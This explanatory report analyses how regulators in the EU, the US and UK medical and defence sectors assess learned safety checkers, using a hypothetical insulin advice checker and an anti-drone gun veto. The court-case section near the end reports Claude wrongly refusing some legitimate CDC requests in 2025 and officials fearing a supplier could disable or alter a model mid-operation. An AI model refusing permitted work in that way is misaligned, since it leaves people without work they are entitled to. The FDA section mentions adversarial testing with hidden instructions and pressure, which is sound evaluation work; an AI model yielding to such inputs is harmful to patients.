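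A company that trains its own classifier can collect evidence at all three stages, but one that rents a general-purpose language model can collect it only at the last. It would have to convince an assessor that output tests make up for the other two. If it can't, the checker is Class III, and TR 5469 offers no adequate method for using it at level A1. The table has the same entry for a Class III checker at level C, although a failure there is not supposed to be critical.

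TR 5469 allows statistical evidence to help justify the use of Class II and Class III technology. It cautions that testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that this interval assumes test data sufficiently similar to real use. It also suggests including rare but serious events in test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. That would help clinicians find faults in how the insulin checker handles pump failures, but the raw miss rate from such a test would no longer be the PFD. To calculate the PFD, they would have to weight the miss rate for each type of demand by how often that type arises in use.

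Designers can also rely less on the learned part. Egawa and Mariani describe three arrangements: a simple back-up that takes over when something detects danger, a supervisor that keeps outputs within fixed limits, and several models whose outputs the system combines. The fixed emergency instructions and maximum-dose rule suggested earlier for the insulin service would be examples of the first two. Engineers like conventional monitors because, as Morikawa and Matsubara explain, a sufficiently independent monitor takes on the required SIL, and the learned component no longer counts as safety-related. The insulin service can use a conventional monitor to catch doses above the maximum. For advice whose danger depends on its meaning, the learned checker is the monitor, so it carries the SIL.

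ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from BSI, Britain's national standards body, the joint working group includes AI specialists and functional safety specialists. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and Part 3 was still a draft in May. Because the draft can change, an insulin case that cited it now would have to name the version.

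### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving behaviour"

Under EU product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for a particular law, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. IEC 61508 did not have that status in 2022, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), but manufacturers could still use it to support their declarations.

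EU law is most explicit about learned safety functions when they are in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, entered into force in July 2023 and will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that a supplier sells separately to fulfil a safety function. A camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close could be one. The regulation does not cover the insulin service, which is not a machine.

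Manufacturers may assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need third-party assessment. These include vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools, and safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A similar category covers such systems when the manufacturer builds them into a machine instead of selling them separately, in which case only the learned system needs third-party assessment.

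The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most deployed models stop learning after training, so the category is very large or very small depending on whether these frozen models count. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that they do. In its view, legislators were concerned about hard-to-predict behaviour that comes from learning, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this interpretation, but the regulation's criteria give that reading some support. One ground for putting a category on the compulsory list is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology, and freezing a model does not remove that uncertainty.

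It seems more plausible that compulsory outside assessment covers frozen models than that it exempts them. If they were exempt, the requirement would apply mainly to components that keep learning in use, which TR 5469 excludes from safety functions altogether, and legislators would have created a special category for products that hardly anyone should be selling. The regulation's wording does support an exemption, since "self-evolving" ordinarily implies change and a frozen model no longer changes. Another part of the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. The rule does not apply yet and no enforcement decision has tested it, but a manufacturer planning to sell a frozen model without outside assessment would be taking a considerable legal risk.

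### "Safety component" in the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, an AI system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws or such a product itself, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Providers of high-risk systems have duties concerning risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no maximum PFD and does not use SILs.

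The EU's definition of a safety component changed on 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. A safety component is still one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, performance or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

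The insulin checker meets the new definition because its purpose is to protect patients. Calling it "quality control" would not take it outside the definition, because a miss could injure somebody. To be high-risk under Article 6(1), it must also meet that article's other conditions, so its status depends on how medical device law classifies the assistant.

The Omnibus also affects what evidence a company can get from its model supplier. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Violations can now lead to fines. For an insulin checker built on a rented model, this agreement might provide some of the missing evidence about data and training, although the law leaves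 the details to the two companies.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products under EU safety legislation. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an insulin checker would probably count as a significant change.

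The Omnibus removes machines from direct application of most of the AI Act and requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The machinery rules on third-party assessment will apply from January 2027, up to a year and a half before the AI-specific requirements. In that interval, assessors will have to apply general machinery requirements to learned safety components. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once those exist.

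### Data and operating conditions in cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft engineers faced these problems early because they wanted cameras and neural networks to recognise people, vehicles and runways. Conventional software standards, such as IEC 61508-3, rely on developers tracing requirements into code and checking it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concluded that the main functional safety standard for road vehicles did not address the particular characteristics of machine learning. The paper recommended separate requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify. It also proposed allowing machine learning only in individual components, because a single network controlling the whole car would make most safety techniques ineffective.

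ISO 21448 (2022) covers cases in which a car is dangerous although nothing in it has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. An annex discusses machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers should specify the inputs the model is meant to handle, manage training and test data as carefully as other safety-related parts of the design, and support their conclusions with an assurance argument. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it has less standing than a full international standard such as ISO 21448.

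The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published non-binding guidance on what it calls learning assurance. Under this guidance, developers first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, such as visibility, runway type and camera angle. They then show that the data cover this domain, that training followed a controlled process, and that the model installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for certifying aircraft products that contain AI. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components.

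A developer of the insulin checker could borrow this approach, though none of these documents covers medical advice. The developer might define the domain as adults with type 1 diabetes who write in English, use one of four named insulins, and have a current prescription on file. Clinicians could then check whether the training and test messages cover every combination of insulin and delivery device. Ordinary software could pass a conversation to a nurse if the prescription is missing or names an insulin other than those four. It could not reliably detect that a patient has borrowed someone else's insulin if the patient doesn't mention it.

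## What medical regulators accept as evidence

Medical regulators ask whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks; they do not ask for a safety integrity level (SIL). They accept several kinds of evidence, from software test records to clinical trials. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when it is used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings.

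The judgment also depends on what patients would do without the device. A miss rate that is acceptable in an insulin service for people who can't reach a nurse until morning may be too high in a clinic where a nurse answers within minutes.

### A risk control has to be shown to work

Most manufacturers handle the risk side of this judgment with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with its own criteria, because the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The standard ranks safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For the insulin service, the safer design might be an assistant that never discusses doses. The learned safeguard is a protective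 measure, and "ask your nurse before changing your dose" is a warning.

ISO 14971 doesn't rule out a learned risk control, but it requires the manufacturer to verify that each control is in place and effective. Engineers can confirm fairly easily that every message goes through the insulin checker. Showing that the checker is effective is harder, and testing the whole service won't do it. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 drafts has a 37% chance of including no dangerous ones, so even a checker that approved everything could pass. Clinicians therefore have to give dangerous drafts directly to the checker and count how many it misses.

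The manufacturer must also look for new risks that the control creates. For the insulin checker, these include false blocks, such as withholding a message that tells a patient to take sugar. If the remaining risk exceeds the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it, the standard allows an argument that the benefits outweigh the risk.

### Software classes

IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. As amended in 2015, it has three classes, which depend on the harm the software could contribute to after allowing for protections outside it:

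- Class A: the software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B: it can, and the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- Class C: it can, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

When choosing a class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so a PFD of 0.004 cannot lower the class. The insulin checker would be in Class C because a miss could kill somebody. An independent checker might justify a lower class for the assistant, but the checker would then need the higher class itself, just as a monitor can take on the required SIL.

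The class determines how much the developer has to document and verify, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Class C requires a detailed design for each unit of software. Engineers can write one for the code that runs a language model, but the trained parameters have no readable design to record. A rented model would also count as "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer would have to specify what it needs from the model and review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. Such lists are useful for an ordinary code library, where each fault is described and often has a fix. The manufacturer can learn almost nothing about how a model will handle insulin from a supplier's general warning that the model can make mistakes.

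### Clinical safety cases in England

England requires something closer to an assurance case. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, each call for a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, must approve the work. These duties can apply to software that is also a medical device.

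Having two cases matters when a safeguard escalates messages. The manufacturer might assume in its case that a nurse reads each escalated message within ten minutes. The hospital would then have to show in its own case that a nurse is on duty at three in the morning, and explain what happens if that nurse is busy. Neither standard sets a maximum miss rate. The 2018 versions predate today's language-model assistants, and NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a company should check which version is in force before it starts.

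### What the UpDoc clearance covered

UpDoc is an app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it in a letter dated 23 December (FDA, 2025) through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's comparison device was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that most AI-enabled devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route.

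The company's summary, which FDA published with the letter, describes the following process:

1. A healthcare provider enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the glucose target, and what to do about particular symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice.
3. The software applies the provider's rule to calculate the next dose. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time.
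4. The app gives the patient the instruction. It may also tell the patient to eat something sweet or contact the provider. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The conversational component, the UpDoc Agent, collects the data and relays the instructions. The FDA's documents never mention a language model, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, calls UpDoc a "clinician-supervised LLM function". In September 2026, however, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 authorised devices with an AI component was a generative AI device. Both statements may be true. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee,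 defines generative AI-enabled devices as those in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. The provider's rule determines the dose, so the agency may not regard the conversation as integral.

The company tested the software under IEC 62304, tested its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and providers could use it without dangerous mistakes. It did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks the entries for non-clinical performance and clinical studies "not applicable".

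Neither document gives an error rate for the conversation, although an error there could matter. A patient might report a glucose of 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and the agent might record 150, which is above the target range. The calculator might then correctly apply the provider's rule to the wrong number and raise the dose when the patient needed sugar. The 20% limit would reduce the harm. The lock has a similar weakness because it works only if the agent recognises "I've come over all wobbly" as a symptom. The company may well have tested such cases, but the public summaries contain no results.

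The UpDoc clearance is good evidence that the FDA will accept a conversational device built around a dosing rule that engineers can read. Even the approved plan for later changes requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic. The clearance provides almost no evidence about learned safeguards, because the documents describe no model that decides whether free-text advice is safe. A company could copy the design and let its assistant relay only calculated instructions. That would remove much of the need for a learned checker, but the assistant could not answer many of the questions patients ask about their insulin.

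### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

For devices that answer open questions, the FDA's fullest statement so far is a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, it proposes no policy changes and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

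A separate draft guidance from FDA (2025), dated 7 January, covers AI-enabled device software more generally. The FDA appears not to have finalized it as of early December 2026.

The discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is whether the function gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports that advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is near the high-risk end, while suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. A conversation that begins with general information can drift into instructions, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

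In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, compares the grid's axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. Lenz correctly reasons that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more probable, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the output is wrong, which the grid does not measure. Two insulin assistants could occupy the same square with miss rates of 1% and 20%. The grid can help the FDA decide how much evidence to demand, but only testing can distinguish those two assistants.

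The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid in principle but calls for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that a small difference in how a company describes a device could greatly change the requirements, and that manufacturers would therefore design around the boundaries. It also objects to treating every patient-facing function as higher risk, and contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The insulin assistant would be high-risk on either view.

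### Benchmarks for the device as deployed

A generative device has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first stage is benchmarking, in which the company runs large sets of test cases without involving patients. The company would test the device as configured for real use, not the underlying language model alone. For the insulin checker, a supplier's benchmark scores for the model would not be enough, because the test would have to include the written policy, the threshold, the prescription data and the fixed emergency messages.

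Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, which cover safety, clinical skill, performance across different patients and inputs, and the behavior of systems that take several steps on their own. The element most relevant to a safeguard is "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". Testers would try to push the device outside its intended use with adversarial prompts, hidden instructions, emotional pressure and long conversations, and the device would fail if it went outside that use or refused too much.

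The paper treats escalation in the same way. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that escalating too rarely may delay care, while escalating too often can cause anxiety, unnecessary treatment and a loss of trust. An insulin checker that sent every message to a nurse would avoid every miss but do badly on this benchmark.

To decide which answers were right, the FDA is considering adjudicators who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. It would expect the same independence from a language model used as an adjudicator. For the insulin checker, this would rule out grading by another model from the same supplier, which might share the checker's mistakes and mark them as correct. An independent adjudicator can still be inaccurate, and Innolitics advises companies to check a language-model adjudicator against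 a sample that people have graded.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, with a record of where the device is unreliable. This seems right for a safeguard, because a checker's knowledge of diabetes is useful only if the checker catches dangerous messages. A high average score could also hide a complete failure on concentrated insulin.

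Lenz raises the more basic problem that the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a generative device. Companies normally derive pass marks from those requirements. The FDA also leaves open how much evidence each part of the grid would need. A company could follow the paper closely and still not know what miss rate would be acceptable.

### Confirmation with clinicians and patients

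Benchmarks may not reflect how people use a device, so the FDA describes five forms of clinical confirmation, listed in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The last column shows how each applies to the insulin checker.

| Form | What happens | A version for the insulin checker |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | Run the checker on old drafts that clinicians have marked |
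| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but its outputs do not affect care | Nurses decide on every message, and the company compares their decisions with the checker's verdicts |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Actors describe falling blood sugar, and observers record which messages reach them |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | Clinicians mark samples of delivered and blocked messages |
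| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Compare severe low blood sugar with and without the service |

A prospective study might not be necessary for every device. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. It has asked for advice on sample sizes, which are especially difficult for safeguards. In the service described earlier, with one unsafe draft a day across 10,000 patients, shadow deployment would take nearly three years to collect 1,000 unsafe drafts. Clinicians could write 1,000 much sooner, but they would have to guess which dangers are common in real use.

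The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a language model could confidentially describe its architecture, training data, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company that rents the model could refer to the file for some of the evidence it cannot collect itself. The FDA acknowledges, however, that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. The device company would still have to demonstrate that its own product is safe.

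### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is that open-ended systems may be hard to evaluate fully in advance. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

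The docket received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff. Innolitics, which said it would file a comment, strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring after it. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies, but its point about unpredicted failures holds regardless. In its comment, the Chamber accepts controls after sale as part of the requirements, provided they are proportionate to the risk.

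Other groups worry about who would do the monitoring. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Monitoring that relies on hospital staff to notice bad advice shifts work to the people who object to it. The manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements in response to an earlier FDA request about AI devices, MedTech Dive reported.

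Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this in practice. The TEMPO pilot goes further by exempting some companies from authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

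For a safeguard that is rarely needed, monitoring is a poor substitute for measuring the miss rate in advance. Suppose the company claims a PFD of 0.004 for the insulin checker, but the true figure is 0.1. With one unsafe draft a day, a dangerous message reaches a patient every ten days on average. If clinicians review a random 1% of delivered messages, they will find one about every 1,000 days, after roughly 100 have reached patients. Reviewing more of the messages that mention doses would speed this up, and injured patients might report some misses. But a test with 1,000 dangerous drafts would have exposed the problem before any patient was at risk.

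Monitoring is much better at discovering which dangers arise. Clinicians writing test drafts may not think of a patient who has borrowed a relative's insulin, but a review of real conversations may reveal several such patients. The FDA could reasonably let a company refine its operational profile after the product goes on sale, if the company has already measured how often the checker misses each known type of dangerous advice.

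## What defence safety rules require

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so defence safety rules are mostly about preventing harm to the wrong people. Suppose an automatic gun protects a military base from small attack drones. Tracking software picks a target, and a learned safeguard examines the camera image and vetoes the shot if it sees a crewed aircraft. The safeguard can make two errors: letting the gun fire at a helicopter (a miss) or vetoing a shot at an attacking drone (a false block). Britain would ask the contractor to argue that the gun is safe. The United States would first assess how much authority the software has over the hazard, then prescribe the work its developers must do.

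### The British safety case

Britain's safety standard for defence contracts is Defence Standard 00-056. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the 2005 issue stopped mandating specific processes and called for safety cases with explicit arguments. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially when they used commercial products. The latest issue appears to be the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023).

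Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence says a safety case should show that the system meets its safety requirements and that every identified risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". That phrase means a contractor must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the gun could also check for the radio transponders that most aircraft carry, the contractor would have to add that check or explain why it isn't worthwhile, even if the miss rate were already low.

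A contractor can offer whatever evidence suits a learned safeguard, including statistical tests, but nobody can be sure beforehand how much evidence the assessor will want.

### The American control categories

The American standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version with Change 1, dated September 2023, as current. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes the standard as stating that engineers cannot estimate software reliability as they do for hardware. The standard therefore grades software by how severe the possible accident is and how much control the software has over it.

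An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable somebody, critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, marginal if it could cost somebody a day's work, and negligible below that. (The standard also sets thresholds for money and environmental damage.) There are five control categories:

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
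| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no opportunity for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and intervene |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent mechanisms have time to intervene; or shows information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard |
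| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information |

Severity and control category together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, as conference slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, show:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
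|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work beyond the initial assessment.

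### Classifying a veto

Shooting down a helicopter would be catastrophic. If the gun fires too quickly for anyone to intervene, the software that decides to fire is in category 1 and gets index 1. This includes the veto, even though it can only stop the gun, because the standard also counts software whose failure would allow an accident.

If an operator has time to stop the gun with a separate switch, the safeguard moves to category 2, but the index is still 1. If instead the operator must pull the trigger, and a transponder check and a map of forbidden firing directions each work independently of the safeguard, the safeguard is in category 3, with index 2. Replacing the veto with a warning might not help, because a warning that requires immediate action is in category 2.

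The difference between index 1 and index 2 matters a great deal for a learned safeguard, because reviewing its code does not reveal its decision rule. Adding independent protections removes the requirement for code analysis, which the safeguard is least able to meet. Design analysis is still required, and it is also difficult.

According to NDIA's slides, if the developers do not complete the required tasks, the safety team assigns the hazard a risk level from another table in the standard. For index 1 that level is "high", and an official with authority to accept high risks must decide whether to go ahead. The American standard therefore doesn't forbid a learned veto, but it counts missing analysis as risk, whereas a British contractor may argue that good test results make up for the gap. The British approach suits learned safeguards better if assessors are demanding, but the American default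 is safer if they are lenient.

Neither approach deals neatly with false blocks. MIL-STD-882E is about accidents, so if a veto lets an enemy drone through, officials may treat it as poor performance rather than a safety matter. The drone could still kill people in the barracks, so an assurance case for the gun should cover both wrongly blocked and wrongly permitted shots.

### JSP 936 and AI in particular

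The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds requirements for AI. It applies five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It covers ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life, but sets no general limit on failure rates. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, explains that staff who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced, and must understand how a system behaves and where its limits are. The gun's crew should therefore know which aircraft the safeguard tends to miss, and in what weather.

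Under later guidance, teams should record the risks and operating environment of each deployed system on a "system card". The law firm Burges Salmon tells suppliers that they will need evidence about the whole system, not only the model's performance figures. A safeguard's score on a library of aircraft photographs would be weak evidence of how it performs with a dirty lens on a vibrating mount. The guidance also treats assurance as a cycle, so the contractor must keep updating the evidence.

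*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and describes practical difficulties in applying them. One obstacle for outsiders is that the second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public (*Supporting Resources*, a page from the same ethics guide).

### Testing and human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as its latest revision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have come out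 by early December, so the 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still seems to be the latest public one.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where the weapon points, which hours it operates and what it may shoot at.

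The directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Developers must test it again if its software changes, including through machine learning. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The drone gun might qualify, but it would still need the testing.

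In December 2024, the department issued Manual 5000.101 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The White House memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days, with publication "where appropriate". Some of those methods may stay classified, so a contractor could have trouble citing them in an assurance case meant for outside readers.

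### DARPA's attempt at guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Assured Autonomy programme in the late 2010s to seek stronger assurance than test results provide. One of the trial systems was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that used images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. A controller used the estimate to steer.

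Fremont and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator and used software to search for conditions, such as times of day and types of cloud, in which it failed. The aircraft sometimes drifted far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked on a running estimate, for use in the assurance case, of the probability that the aircraft would keep to its limits. The system could use this estimate to decide when to take precautions, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the statistical model behind it.

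Katz and colleagues at Stanford (2021) proved that a similar taxiing network keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, for any runway picture that a second network can generate. Pictures have too many pixels for anyone to check every possible input, so the researchers trained the second network to generate pictures from a few numbers, including the aircraft's position and heading. They then joined the two networks and analysed every combination of those numbers. The proof does not cover a tyre mark that the second network never draws.

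DARPA's newer AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about the abilities of AI models more generally. For the gun, somebody would need a generator that covers helicopters in smoke, at dusk and from every angle, and would have to show that it omits nothing important.

### Little combat data, and an enemy who learns

Suppose an army has 50 of these guns, and each wrongly selects a crewed aircraft once every two years. That makes 25 demands a year, so collecting 1,000 real ones would take 40 years. Engineers have to use simulators and staged flights instead, and guess what combat will look like.

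Wrong assumptions about the operational profile have killed people even when the software involved no machine learning. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq.

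Enemies can also change the profile on purpose. Suppose the safeguard wrongly vetoes 1% of shots at ordinary attack drones, but 60% of shots at drones with lights like a helicopter's. If one drone in 100 had such lights during trials, the measured false block rate was about 1.6%. Once the enemy notices and puts these lights on every drone, the rate rises to 60%. The army could raise the veto threshold so the gun fires more readily, but it would then also fire at more real helicopters.

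An enemy who captured one gun could practise on it without limit outside battle, and any trick that works on it should work on every gun with the same model. The assurance case therefore has to cover how quickly the army would notice a new trick and what the crew would do in the meantime.

### Who controls the safeguard

A military that buys a model also has to ask whether the supplier could change what the model blocks. American courts considered this in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a department memorandum warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation.

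The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The evidence was that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The version for national security customers had a safeguard that recorded risk scores but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

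The order also describes false blocks in 2025, when the supplier's general settings caused the ordinary commercial version of Claude to refuse some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court saw no sign of malice.

The D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a broader law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not decide the case, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems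 that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" here meant deliberate subversion and that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

The two rulings concern different statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. Whatever the courts decide, the White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a mission system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

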